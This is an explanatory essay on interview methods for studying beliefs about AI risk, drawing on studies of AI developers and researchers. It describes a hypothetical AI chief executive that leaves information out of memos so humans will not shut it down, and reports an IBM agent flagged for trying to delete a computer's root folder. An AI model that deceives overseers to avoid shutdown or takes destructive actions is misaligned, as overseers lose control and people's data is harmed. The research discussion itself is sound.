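# Interviewing developers, regulators and the public about AI risk: methods, findings and reliability

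## What is a research interview, and how does it become evidence of belief?

A research interview is a conversation that a researcher arranges, records and analyses to learn something from another person. Social scientists rely heavily on interviews to study what people believe and why. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), interviewers have talked to the engineers and scientists who build AI systems, other staff at the companies that sell them, the officials who write rules for them, and members of the public. They usually want to learn about safety-relevant beliefs, which are beliefs about a danger, its likelihood or its control that could change what a person or institution does about safety. For example, an engineer may believe that a model could help someone make a weapon, and that the company's tests would catch the problem before release.

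Interviews come in several forms. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher has a fixed list of topics but can follow up on the answers. In a narrative interview, the researcher asks for a story or a remembered episode and lets the respondent tell it before probing. An elite interview is with someone whose position gives them rare knowledge or power, such as the head of safety at a frontier AI company (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models). Such people tend to be hard to reach and easy to identify. Researchers have recently begun to use AI-led interviews, in which a language model asks the questions and chooses the follow-ups.

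### What an interview can and cannot show

A questionnaire fixes the wording of the questions and usually of the answers. Suppose two people tick yes when asked whether AI poses "a serious risk". One may be thinking of bad medical advice from chatbots and the other of humans losing control over machines, but their answers will be recorded as the same. An interviewer can ask each of them what they meant by risk, how sure they are, what would change their mind, and whether their worries about different dangers are connected.

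Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, argue that interviews suit the study of how people classify things, what they imagine and what they feel, much of which an observer would never see in behaviour. Swidler's own research on how middle-class Americans talk about love illustrates this. She asked for an example whenever a respondent offered a generalisation, and sometimes challenged the person's reasoning more aggressively than textbooks recommend. She found that people could draw on several contradictory arguments, and that they thought about love in one way when deciding whether to commit to someone and in quite another when keeping a relationship going. A single survey item would have recorded only one of these arguments.

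Besides surveys, another alternative to interviews is the Delphi panel, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see how the others rated and why, and may then revise. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three. Between rounds, the panellists received histograms of the ratings and the anonymised written reasons. This method produces figures that interviews could not. For instance, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent on average if companies and governments carried on as they were. ("Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights and institutions on a comparable scale.) The final ratings also reflect a different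 kind of belief from the one an interviewer hears, because panellists had seen what their peers thought before giving them.

The experts on that panel gave low ratings to the risk of harm to AI systems themselves, but their written comments showed that they had read the question in different ways. When they rated who was responsible, some had in mind harm to AI systems and others harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main charts and warned against taking the low ratings to mean that the experts thought the risk unimportant. The differences came to light only through open-ended answers, the kind of material an interview consists of.

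An interview study cannot show how common a belief is. If 18 of 25 engineers say that testing is rushed, that describes those 25 people, whom the researcher picked because they had something to say. Estimating the share among all engineers requires a large sample, preferably a random one. Surveys on AI do not always have such a sample either. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used surveys of the public and found a median sample of 607 people. Fourteen of the papers described their sample as representative, but they used the word inconsistently. In 38 of the 44, the researchers had no feedback from participants while designing the study, so nobody outside the team could object to its concepts before the questions went out. Interviewing people beforehand is one fairly cheap way to give them that chance.

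### The steps of a study

In an imaginary study, a team wants to know whether engineers at frontier AI companies believe that commercial pressure shortens safety testing.

The team starts by deciding whom to ask. Most interview studies use a purposive sample, in which respondents are chosen for what they know or represent rather than at random. Here the team might choose engineers from several companies who have taken part in a decision to release a model. It might include some who do not work on safety, because a sample of only safety staff would probably lean towards worry. Careful selection also makes comparison possible. When Lamont compared how French and American men judge one another's worth, she matched the two groups on education and occupation so that differences in their answers could not simply reflect class.

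Researchers then invite people to take part, often through snowball sampling, in which earlier respondents recommend new ones. This reaches people whom a cold email does not, but respondents tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Response rates can still be low. For their Delphi panel, Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. Other panellists volunteered through a public form, and the team acknowledges that they may be more concerned about AI risk than experts at large. An interview study that recruits by open call has the same problem.

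Before recording, the researcher explains the purpose of the study, who will see the transcript and how quotations will appear, and asks for consent. Anonymity can be hard to deliver, because removing a name does little to protect someone who was one of four people in the room when a company decided to release a model. The researcher can make the person's job title less specific, leave out identifying details or let respondents check their quotations, but each of these protections removes some of the evidence. Littoz-Monnet (2023), in *Controversies in Interview Research*, points out that an interpretation can harm even elite respondents or their careers when they reject it, and that the researcher alone controls the interpretation once the interview is over.

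The topic guide lists what the conversation should cover. Mason (2002) describes it as a set of starting points and thinks a qualitative researcher is unlikely to have a complete, ordered script of questions. Wording still matters because a question can suggest its own answer, as "Did commercial pressure cut the testing short?" does. A more open question is "How did the team decide that testing was finished?"

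Much of the value of an interview comes from probing, which means asking follow-up questions to get an example, a reason or a second reason. Small and Cook (2021), in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, describe a study of why parents in East and South Asia preferred sons. At first the parents each gave one practical reason, such as that only men were strong enough for the hardest work in the fields. When probed, they also spoke of beliefs about ancestor worship and of kinship rules under which a married daughter cuts ties with her birth family. The researchers judged these reasons to be more central. Small and Cook call the tendency to stop at the first sufficient reason "single-motive bias". In an interview about AI risk, an engineer who blames the launch date for thin testing might add, if asked, that nobody on the team knew which further test would have settled the matter, which would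 be a different safety problem.

Transcription turns the recording into text. In *Qualitative Interviews in Psychology*, Potter and Hepburn (2005) estimate that an hour of talk takes four to six hours to transcribe plainly, laid out like a play, and twenty hours or more if the transcript also marks pauses, overlaps and intonation. At those rates, 25 one-hour interviews would take 100 to 150 hours to transcribe plainly and at least 500 hours to transcribe in detail. Speech-recognition software now does much of the plain transcription.

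The researchers then code the transcripts, which means labelling passages by theme so that they can compare and count them. They define each label, apply it, and revise the definition if it fits the passages badly. They then group related labels into broader themes. For example, "rival's release", "investor expectations" and "launch date" might all belong under "pressure from outside the team".

Labelling involves judgement, so two people often code the same transcripts independently and then measure how closely their labels match, which is called intercoder agreement. For example, two coders might read 25 transcripts and decide whether the engineer in each one says that commercial pressure shortened testing.

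| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| **Coder A: no** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 16 | 9 | 25 |

They agree on 14 + 6 = 20 transcripts out of 25, a raw agreement of 0.80. Some of that would have come about by luck. Coder A says yes to 17 of the 25 (0.68) and coder B to 16 (0.64). If each handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say yes with probability 0.68 × 0.64, or about 0.44, and both would say no with probability 0.32 × 0.36, or about 0.12. Before rounding, the two add up to 0.55. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, compares the agreement above chance that the coders reached with the most they could have reached:

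κ = (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two coders were a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which researchers commonly call "moderate". The 80 per cent figure makes their agreement sound much stronger than that. They should go back to the five transcripts on which they disagreed. Perhaps coder A counted "we were in a hurry" as commercial pressure, while coder B wanted some mention of a customer or a competitor. They would then tighten the definition and code again.

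When almost everyone in a sample says the same thing, kappa can be low even if the coders were careful. If the coders had both said yes on 20 transcripts, both said no on none and split 3 and 2 as before, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would rise to about 0.82 and kappa would fall to roughly −0.11. A high kappa doesn't show that respondents were truthful, because it measures only whether two readers understood the transcripts alike.

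The team has to decide when to stop recruiting. The usual rule is to stop when new interviews produce no new themes, a point called saturation. Saturation applies only to the kind of person already in the sample. Engineers from one company may well start repeating each other by the twelfth interview, but an engineer from a competitor could still raise something none of them had mentioned.

### Three things an answer may express

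Suppose a policy manager at an AI company tells an interviewer that the company would delay a model if safety tests went badly. The manager may privately believe this. They may be stating the company's position because that is their job. Or the statement may describe how they will act, so that they will argue for a delay if the results are bad. These can be true in any combination. For example, a manager who privately doubts that the company would ever wait might still give the interviewer the official position, and then argue for a delay when the company makes its decision.

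It is often hard to tell from the words alone which of these a researcher has. Littoz-Monnet notes that senior officials of international organisations may keep to an "official" discourse and leave out the politics behind it. Potter and Hepburn examine a subtler case, in which an interviewer addressed a schoolteacher, within one question, both as "you" and as one of "teachers". She answered that all teachers are stressed. We can't tell from the transcript whether she was describing her own state, speaking for her profession or doing some of both.

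The gap between words and actions has the longest research record. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) describes a 1930s study in which the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds and were turned away once. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. A more recent study found the opposite mismatch. Employers' answers to a hypothetical case suggested that 61.7 per cent would call back a black applicant with a criminal record, but only 14.7 per cent did so when such applicants applied. Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do from what they say.

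Despite these cases, words can sometimes predict deeds. Jerolmack and Khan themselves mention that attitudes and behaviour match closely in studies of voting. Others have replied that talk is itself a kind of action, as *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) reports. An older example in Jerolmack and Khan's article supports this. Residents of a small Kansas community maintained in public that drinking was wrong, and the town voted to stay officially dry, but many of them drank moderately at home. Their public belief was a better guide to the vote than to their private drinking. A safety commitment that few employees privately believe in could similarly bind a company's formal decisions while employees work around it in daily practice.

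Small and Cook conclude that "do people do what they say?" is several questions. People may misreport what they believe, what they did, what they would do or why they acted. Evidence that would settle one of these questions may be useless for another.

Organisational identification, one of two influences on respondents that recur in this kind of research, is the degree to which people define themselves by their membership of an organisation. An engineer who says "we" when talking about the company and takes criticism of it personally identifies with it strongly. Such an engineer may sincerely give a flattering account of the company, and psychologists have run experiments on the extent of this effect.

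Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Its direction depends on whose approval the speaker wants. The same engineer might play down a worry in front of a manager and play it up in front of a safety campaigner. Interviewers have techniques for reducing this bias, with varying success.

### Reports of belief or products of the conversation

Many social scientists reject the assumption, made so far in this account, that respondents have beliefs which the interviewer should uncover with as little distortion as possible. Littoz-Monnet describes two camps. The first, which she calls positivist, sees the interviewer as something like a miner who digs up knowledge that is already there. Positivists worry about leading questions, bad memory and evasive respondents, and their main remedy is triangulation, which means checking what people say against other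 kinds of evidence, such as documents, behaviour or other witnesses. The second camp, the interpretivists, sees an answer as an attempt to make sense of things in a particular setting, and as worth studying as such. On this view, bias is not a fault to remove, and triangulation is redundant.

Potter and Hepburn give the second camp its most concrete evidence, from their own research. They first print the schoolteacher's answer as most articles would, as a free-standing statement that teachers are stressed and may therefore react badly to children. Then they restore the interviewer's side. The interviewer had asked whether constraints on teachers' time and resources made it harder to do the job well, and murmured agreement during the answer, at one point with an emphatic "oh yeah". The idea that teachers work under constraint had come from the interviewer. Potter and Hepburn warn that researchers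 who work like this may end up collecting their own categories back from the respondents. The same could happen in a study of AI if an interviewer asks whether competition makes safety work harder, an engineer says that everybody is under pressure, and the researcher publishes the answer without the question.

Whitaker and Atkinson (2019), in *Authenticity and the interview*, go further and argue that an interview gives no access to private feeling. They think researchers should analyse a sincere-sounding voice as a performance of sincerity. Their example is "Peter", who directed services for disabled children in an English county. The interviewer had come for basic facts about the organisation and asked fewer than ten questions in almost two hours. Peter spoke with feeling about training in 1981 at a hospital with 800 beds and locked wards, and about later managing a team that closed a hospital.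 Whitaker and Atkinson read this as a familiar type of story, about a survivor formed by hardship, through which Peter presents himself as a certain kind of manager.

Hughes, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Performative Talk*, accept that interviews don't give direct access to what people think. But they object that the "radical critique" of interviews reduces everything to performance, and that it confuses what people can say in an interview with what a researcher can use the interview to say about the world. Hammersley (2017), in *Interview data*, defends two ordinary uses of interviews, drawing on what informants know and inferring what members of a group typically believe. In a later contribution, Hammersley separates practical caution about taking answers at face value from philosophical doubt about whether they can be evidence of anything outside the interview. This distinction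 seems right, since a court may distrust a witness and check the testimony against phone records while still accepting that testimony can be about events.

Whitaker and Atkinson hold a milder position than their critics had thought. In their *Response to Hughes, Hughes, Sykes and Wright*, they write that researchers can study the form of talk without denying that it refers to things in the world or implying that informants are liars. Defenders of interviewing have also made concessions. Lamont and Swidler warn that interviews encourage people to tell a more coherent story than they lived, because a life seems, in hindsight, to have had a direction all along. *The softness of hard data* traces how contact between researchers and participants affects laboratory and other quantitative studies too, not only interviews.

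How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone studying how AI companies justify themselves to outsiders can analyze the transcript without finding out whether the speaker meant what they said. Someone asking whether engineers expect their tests to catch a dangerous model needs the answers to be evidence of what engineers think outside the interview, so triangulation is necessary. In either case, readers need to see what prompted the answer. Potter and Hepburn ask researchers to print the question with the reply, and to state how they approached respondents, in what role they addressed them, and what they told them the interview was for. The role deserves particular care with company staff, because an engineer who accepts an invitation addressed to "a safety researcher at" a named company has some reason to think they are expected to speak for the company.

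## How do stories and recalled episodes reveal beliefs about risk?

An engineer can answer "Is this model dangerous?" with "All technology carries risks" or the company's official position, without thinking of anything that has ever happened. "Tell me about the last time a test result worried your team" is harder to answer with a slogan, because the engineer has to pick an event, describe what happened in order and say who did what.

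Hollway and Jefferson (2008), in *The free association narrative interview method*, printed a failed pilot interview from their study of fear of crime to show how the direct approach goes wrong. Jefferson asked a woman called Ann which crime she most feared, and she answered, "An offence against the person probably". When he asked what she had done when someone hurt her, she said that it depended, then described her "usual response" of going into shock for a couple of days. She also mentioned that she had once called the police, when her children were involved in an incident with a former partner. Jefferson stuck to his list and asked what other things she did. Both researchers already knew that Ann had lived through violence from a partner, and Hollway knew that she could tell stories about her experiences in ordinary conversation.

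Hollway and Jefferson explain the failure in two ways. Ann had learned from the question-and-answer format to work out what the interviewer wanted, and general statements protected her from painful memories. The transcript supports the first explanation well, since Ann keeps asking Jefferson what he means. The second comes from psychoanalytic theory and is much harder to confirm from a transcript. Company staff have a simpler reason to stay general, because general answers are unlikely to get them into trouble.

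### Techniques and their prompts

A narrative interview might open with "Tell me the story of the last model your team released, from the first safety test to the launch." *From symptom onset to treatment initiation*, a protocol for interviewing older people with tuberculosis in the English Midlands, adapts a widely used scheme from Jovchelovitch and Bauer's *Narrative interviewing* (2000). The opening question sets where the story starts and ends. The interviewer then listens with few interruptions, and afterwards uses the person's own words to ask about key events, without asking for opinions or judgements. At the end, the interviewer checks that the person is happy with what they have shared.

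Hollway and Jefferson advise turning every topic into a request for a story, so that "What do you most fear?" becomes "tell me about a time when you were fearful". They also advise against asking "why", because Ann had answered a "why" question with a theory. An interviewer who gets the story first can still follow Small and Cook's advice to probe for second and third reasons afterwards. Hollway and Jefferson also asked how crime had affected people's lives without assuming that they had been victims, and several young men talked about their own involvement in crime. Asking an engineer about "times when testing got cut short" similarly leaves open whether the engineer was the one who cut it short.

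In the critical incident technique, which is narrower, the interviewer asks for a factual account of a specific event that affected an outcome. The psychologist John Flanagan developed it during the Second World War to find out what made pilots effective, and described it in *The critical incident technique* (1954). Woolsey (1986), in an article with the same title, quotes one of the wartime prompts. Pilots were asked to think of an occasion in combat when they had personally felt disoriented or had strong vertigo, and to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt" that brought it on. An interviewer studying AI risk could say: "Think of a time when a test result changed a release decision, or should have. What happened first?"

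Researchers using this technique count incidents rather than people. As a rule of thumb, Woolsey suggests stopping when 100 further incidents add only two or three new kinds of critical behaviour. Reaching that point may take 100 incidents or several thousand, depending on the subject. In *Development and Evaluation of the NOTSS Behaviour Rating System for Intraoperative Surgery*, Yule, Flin and colleagues (2009) used the technique with 27 consultant surgeons to identify the non-technical skills they relied on in the operating theatre. According to the Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for designers, people may hold back incidents that reflect badly on them, or may describe what typically happens instead of what did happen. The site recommends more structure to address the second problem.

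Mental models interviews examine what people believe causes a danger. Researchers first work with experts to draw an "influence diagram", in which arrows join the factors that affect the outcome. They then ask other people to explain the danger in their own words, and compare these explanations with the diagram. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, describe the aim as getting people to talk as much as possible while imposing as few of other people's ideas and terms as possible. An interviewer could open with "Tell me how an AI system could come to cause serious harm", and follow up with "You mentioned hackers. Can you say more about that?" In the team's early interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, the interviewer finished the open follow-ups before moving to specific questions. In *Sample transcripts of mental model interviews*,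 one respondent asked for information and the interviewer put off answering, presumably because the answer would have changed the beliefs under study.

The comparison can expose mistakes by the public or by experts. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, report that householders thought radon was a long-lasting contaminant, like toxic waste, when it is easy to deal with. In Kenya, experts wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant but did not know that consumers were refusing to buy the treated birds because they feared the chemicals. An interview about AI might reveal that someone believes a company can switch off a model that other people have already downloaded. For more speculative dangers, such as loss of control, experts disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram, so researchers may need more than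 one expert diagram.

Mental models studies can be small. Nuclear Engineering International describes interviews about ionising radiation with around 15 people in each of four European countries, because earlier research had found that interviewing more people revealed no major new mental models. Morgan and colleagues follow their interviews with a questionnaire for a larger sample to learn how common each belief is.

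The last technique uses events that have not happened. The researcher describes a future or starts a story, and the respondent continues it: "It is a year from now, and your company has withdrawn its newest model after an accident. How did it come to that?" *Schema and Narrative Analysis*, a set of university course notes by Card, lists sentence completion and responses to vignettes (short invented cases) among the ways to bring out shared assumptions. A study of users of the chatbot Claude used a hopeful variant, asking what they would do with a magic wand. An invented accident lets an engineer describe a plausible failure without disclosing a real one. However, the answer shows only what the engineer finds plausible. It is weak evidence of how likely they think the accident is, and weaker evidence of what they would do, since people can mispredict their own behavior, as employers did about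 their hiring in Jerolmack and Khan's example.

### Getting candid talk on the record

For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) used no prepared questions. They said they were interested in risk and let each person talk about their work. They spoke for about five hours in total with five people from three organisations. Three worked for a medical device manufacturer, one was a cyber-security expert studying machine learning in vehicles, and one was a policy expert who had worked for the UK's medical devices regulator. "Epistopics", a term from the sociologist Mike Lynch, are topics of knowledge such as measurement or proof, studied as people deal with them in practice. They are "iterable" because other researchers can pursue the same topic in another workplace.

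The cyber-security expert, whom they call Robert, described the safety engineers who had to sign off a car's braking system. The system had between 18 and 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning, but the engineers had told interviewers that there was no machine learning on the vehicle. Asking the engineers how dangerous the machine learning was could not have revealed this, because they did not know it was there. The research director at the device company described software that sorted medical images and passed the 10 per cent it was unsure about to a human. Some customers complained about having to look at these images, and the company discussed how much accuracy to give up for more automation.

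Crabtree and colleagues write that practitioners commonly talk candidly about AI risk but that such talk is hard to get "on the record". The first claim comes from their own experience, not from measurement, but they met the difficulty directly in this research. Many partners in their wider project refused to go on the record at all. The device company did so only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the researchers needed its approval before using reports of the discussions, so the published stories include only what the company allowed.

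The researchers argue that their findings apply beyond the five people they studied because the risks come from how the work is organised rather than being private opinions. Safety engineers probably misunderstand the braking systems of some other cars too, but a study of five people can't show how common the problem is.

The study also dates from an earlier period of AI. Its medical participants worried about models that keep learning after regulatory approval, and described freezing, or "cementing", a model before sale as the answer. By 2026, many developers were building agents, products that use tools and take a series of actions towards a goal with some independence. An agent may choose different tools and steps in similar situations even when its model is frozen.

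### Thirty-five developers at IBM

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of such agents, each from a different product team at IBM. Each developer first completed a questionnaire, choosing from eight principles, including privacy, fairness and accountability, the three that most concerned them for their product, and rating how relevant various risks were to it. The interview took about an hour.

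The interview began with simple questions about the agent, its users and the developer's role in the team. Then, for each of the three principles, the interviewer asked the developer to recall the last time the team had discussed a specific risk related to it, and to explain why that risk was important for the agent and whether it arose because the product was an agent. Next, the developer ranked five risks that the researchers had picked at random from those the developer had rated relevant, and explained why the top and bottom risks were placed there.

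For the final task, the developer chose a risk that the team had tried to reduce and drew a "bow-tie" diagram, a tool from older safety-critical industries. The diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the risk, and protective controls, which limit the damage, go between the risk and its consequences. If the risk is that an agent deletes the wrong files, a preventive control might make the agent ask for confirmation, and a protective control might make its actions reversible. The interviewer asked what had been difficult about each control and what the team had given up for it. The task resembles a mental models interview, except that the researchers did not compare the drawings with an expert's.

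Lee and colleagues sorted what they heard into awareness of risks, motivation to act on them and ability to do so. The table lists some of the most common themes.

| | Theme | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| **Awareness** | Inaccurate output, worse over many steps | 19 |
| | Actions that are hard to explain or trace | 16 |
| | Leaks of company secrets or personal data | 14 |
| | Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
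| **Motivation** | Engineering cost of safeguards | 22 |
| | Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
| | Time pressure | 9 |
| **Ability** | Safeguards that behave inconsistently | 17 |
| | Lack of mature safeguards | 13 |
| | Difficulty of assessing the risk | 10 |

These are counts of people who brought something up, so a developer missing from a row may simply have talked about other things.

Some answers were as concrete as the method is meant to produce. One developer said the company's cyber-security team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Another, whose agent handled credit card enquiries, said mistakes were intolerable because regulations applied, but elsewhere in the interview called regulatory concerns "not really my concern". These statements are compatible if the developer thinks the rules matter but are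 somebody else's responsibility. A single rating of how much the developer cared about regulation would not have shown this distinction.

Developers prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, legal compliance or the client's wishes. Some also gave a risk higher priority because nobody yet knew how to fix it. When they acted, they often made the product less of an agent, such as by replacing its free choice of steps with a fixed workflow. Others had a second language model check the first, but worried that the checker could fail in the same way. One developer had settled for a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution".

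Lee and colleagues mainly conclude that developers think about risks to the product and the business before wider harms such as job losses and loss of privacy. The prompts probably contributed to this result. The interviewer asked developers to rank risks by importance "for this particular AI agent", and a developer who takes that literally will put a malfunction above unemployment, whatever they think about unemployment. The finding on privacy also needs care, because 14 developers did raise leaks of confidential or personal information. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have been aware of the wider harms. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that these developers, when describing their work, seldom mentioned such harms as something their team had to deal with.

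Hao-Ping Lee, the first author, carried out all the interviews while working at IBM Research, and the three people who coded the transcripts were also IBM employees. An internal committee reviewed the study and barred the researchers from collecting participants' age or gender. The paper discusses affiliation only as a possible bias in the analysis, which the team tried to limit by having co-authors from outside IBM help develop the codes and themes. It also lists as limitations that all the developers came from one company and that they may be unusually aware of risk because they had experience addressing it. It does not consider whether they spoke differently to a fellow employee.

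Being interviewed by a colleague could have made developers more candid or less. A colleague understands the tools, and a developer can discuss an unreleased product with them more freely than with a stranger. But the colleague may also know the developer's manager. The blunt remarks about disclaimers and deadlines show that developers were willing to criticise their own products, but we can't tell from them whether anyone kept quiet about something more serious.

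Even so, the study adds a good deal to the 2024 conversations. It has seven times as many participants. Lee and colleagues also gave every participant the same tasks and published the interview questions, so another team could repeat the study at a different company, ideally with an outside interviewer.

### Can a story be trusted?

Vivid stories call for caution because they can seem more honest than opinions. Atkinson and Silverman (1997), in *Kundera's Immortality*, complain of a "stubbornly persistent Romantic impulse" in sociology to treat personal experience as authentic. People reconstruct the past when they talk about it, adjust it to the listener, and choose the episodes worth telling. An agent that tries to get into the root folder is easier to tell a story about than a team that drops one test a month for a year, though the dropped tests could well be more dangerous. The critical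 incident technique is especially prone to this problem because interviewers ask for events that stand out.

Hollway and Jefferson concede that people alter their stories to protect themselves, but argue that a story still ties the teller to real events. The oral historian Candida Smith (2002) defends even inaccurate stories, because errors and omissions can show how narrators explain what happened. Suppose an engineer recalls that the safety team held up a launch, when a chip shortage actually caused the delay. The mistake suggests that the engineer sees safety work as an obstacle, but the researcher can draw this conclusion only after finding out what caused the delay.

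The best reply to the sceptics is therefore that an episode can be checked. The tuberculosis researchers plan to compare each patient's story with the accounts in the family doctor's notes and hospital letters. If a security team flagged an agent at IBM, there is probably a message or log entry about it, whereas no record could confirm or refute "we take security seriously". Woolsey, following Flanagan, proposes judging reports without documents, by accepting those with full and precise details and doubting vague ones. This test is much weaker, because a practised storyteller can supply details. Even a perfect match with the records would confirm only that the event happened, not what the engineer concluded from it.

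In practice, few people can check these stories. Lee and colleagues promised developers to de-identify the recordings, and Crabtree and colleagues' data remain under the non-disclosure agreement. Those protections helped people tell their stories, but they also prevent outside readers from tracing a story to the product, the date or the colleague who could confirm it. Researchers who want both candour and verification have to arrange access to the records before the interviews begin, and they usually have to ask the company for that access if it is private.

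## What did AI researchers say, and did the interview change their minds?

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates gave them arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, asked what they thought, and often debated their answers. When Gates wrote to most of them again that summer, half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This was encouraging for anyone who hoped to persuade researchers, but it makes the interviews harder to use as evidence of what researchers believed.

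### An invitation that left out AI safety

Gates invited people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Of the 97 respondents, 92 came from this pool and five came through recommendations. *Interviews*, a page on the project's website, describes the 92 as randomly selected.

The invitation offered payment and described a study of how active AI researchers saw AI and the future of the field. It left out AI safety because, as Gates (2022) explained in a talk that June, mentioning risks from advanced AI could have biased the sample. This omission largely avoided the bias towards worried volunteers that Saeri and colleagues acknowledged.

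However, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference authors replied, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time and liked talking about their work, wanted to help or wanted the money. With so few replies, drawing names at random does not produce a random sample of researchers. Of the 97 respondents, 87 were men, 66 worked only in universities and 38 were PhD students.

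Leaving out the topic also fits poorly with the usual practice of explaining a study's purpose beforehand. *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a transcript labelled with a code instead of a name, records a conversation with a computational neuroscientist. After the last question, the neuroscientist asked what the interview was for, and Gates only then mentioned being part of the AI alignment community, a network of people who want to make sure that AI systems do what humans intend. Telling respondents this at the start might make their answers more polite or more defensive, but they would also know who was interviewing them.

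### Two arguments for risk

Gates started with open questions about the benefits and risks of AI and about what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Gates then asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would ever exist and, if so, when, loosely describing it as AI with the mental abilities to do every current human job, including that of a chief executive.

The next two questions used this imaginary AI chief executive to introduce arguments. In the first, the AI's owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody yet knows how to turn human values into a mathematical goal, so the system may pursue what its designers wrote down instead of what they meant. Gates asked whether the respondent agreed that this problem, known as the alignment problem, would affect highly intelligent systems and was dangerous.

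In the other argument, humans must approve the AI's plans based on a one-page memo. The AI notices that they shut it down when a memo contains certain information, so it leaves that information out. It has no built-in wish to survive, but it can't make a profit while switched off. Gates called this an instrumental incentive, because avoiding shutdown is a means to almost any goal. He again asked whether the argument was right and whether the danger was real.

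Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled the transcripts by theme and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the results, according to the announcement of the *AI Risk Discussions* website. Shermohammed counted a respondent as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point in the conversation.

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| **Called it valid at some point** | 55 | 55 |
| **Answered but never called it valid** | 40 | 36 |
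| **No usable answer** | 2 | 6 |
| **Called it invalid at some point** | 58 | 51 |

The last row overlaps with the first. Of the 58 people who called the alignment argument invalid at some point, at most 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid. Under Shermohammed's rule, 55 of the 95 people who answered (58 per cent) accepted the argument. If anyone who ever rejected it had been counted as a sceptic instead, the share who accepted it would have been 39 per cent at most. Both figures fairly describe the same conversations, so it would be wrong to cite these interviews as evidence that most AI researchers accepted the alignment argument in 2022, or that most rejected it.

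The labelling adds more uncertainty because Huang did most of it alone. Gates made occasional corrections but did not check every label. No second person coded the transcripts independently, so the team could not measure intercoder agreement.

Some researchers who rejected the alignment argument expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch failures in testing before release. Others thought that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or pointed out that humans aren't aligned with one another. The most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that designers would not give a system such a goal and that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen people considered deliberate misuse a bigger problem than those described in either argument, and eleven said that humanity faced worse dangers than AGI. Russia invaded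 Ukraine while the interviews were going on, and Gates suspected that this affected how people talked about catastrophe.

Seventy-three people said during their interviews that AGI would arrive. Of these, 32 per cent gave a date within 50 years, 40 per cent said 50 to 200 years, 18 per cent said more than 200 years and 28 per cent gave a very wide range, with some people giving more than one answer. Thirty people said it would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date. In the four of these nine transcripts that the team checked, the date came later in the conversation, which suggests that the respondents changed their minds as they talked. All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest.

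About three quarters of the respondents had heard of "AI safety", but only 41 per cent had heard of "AI alignment". Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard the term. Some had probably thought about the problem under another name. Others must have been forming an opinion on the spot, so their answers show how they reacted to Gates's argument rather than what they already believed.

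### The follow-up

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed three yes-or-no questions to 86 of the respondents. The other 11 had already agreed to publication of their anonymised transcripts. Of the 82 people who replied, 72 also agreed to publication, so 83 transcripts could go online. Forty-two of the 82 (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work.

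The 51 per cent is hard to interpret because the interviewer did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. A researcher might have become more worried about AI, more confident that the worries were mistaken, or more interested in the subject. Among those who answered the follow-up, people who had rejected the alignment argument were somewhat more likely to report a lasting effect (60 per cent of 35) than people who had called it valid (45 per cent of 47). There was no such pattern for the argument about instrumental incentives. Social desirability bias may also have raised the total, since the question came from the interviewer, whom many respondents had apparently liked.

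The figure is more believable because people were fairly consistent about whether the conversation had affected them. Near the end of many interviews, Gates asked whether the respondent had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of the 58 people with an answer (41 per cent) said yes. The true share was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023), Gates reports a correlation of 0.49 between that answer and a lasting effect months later, among the strongest of the many correlations tested. A wish to please the interviewer could also produce such consistency.

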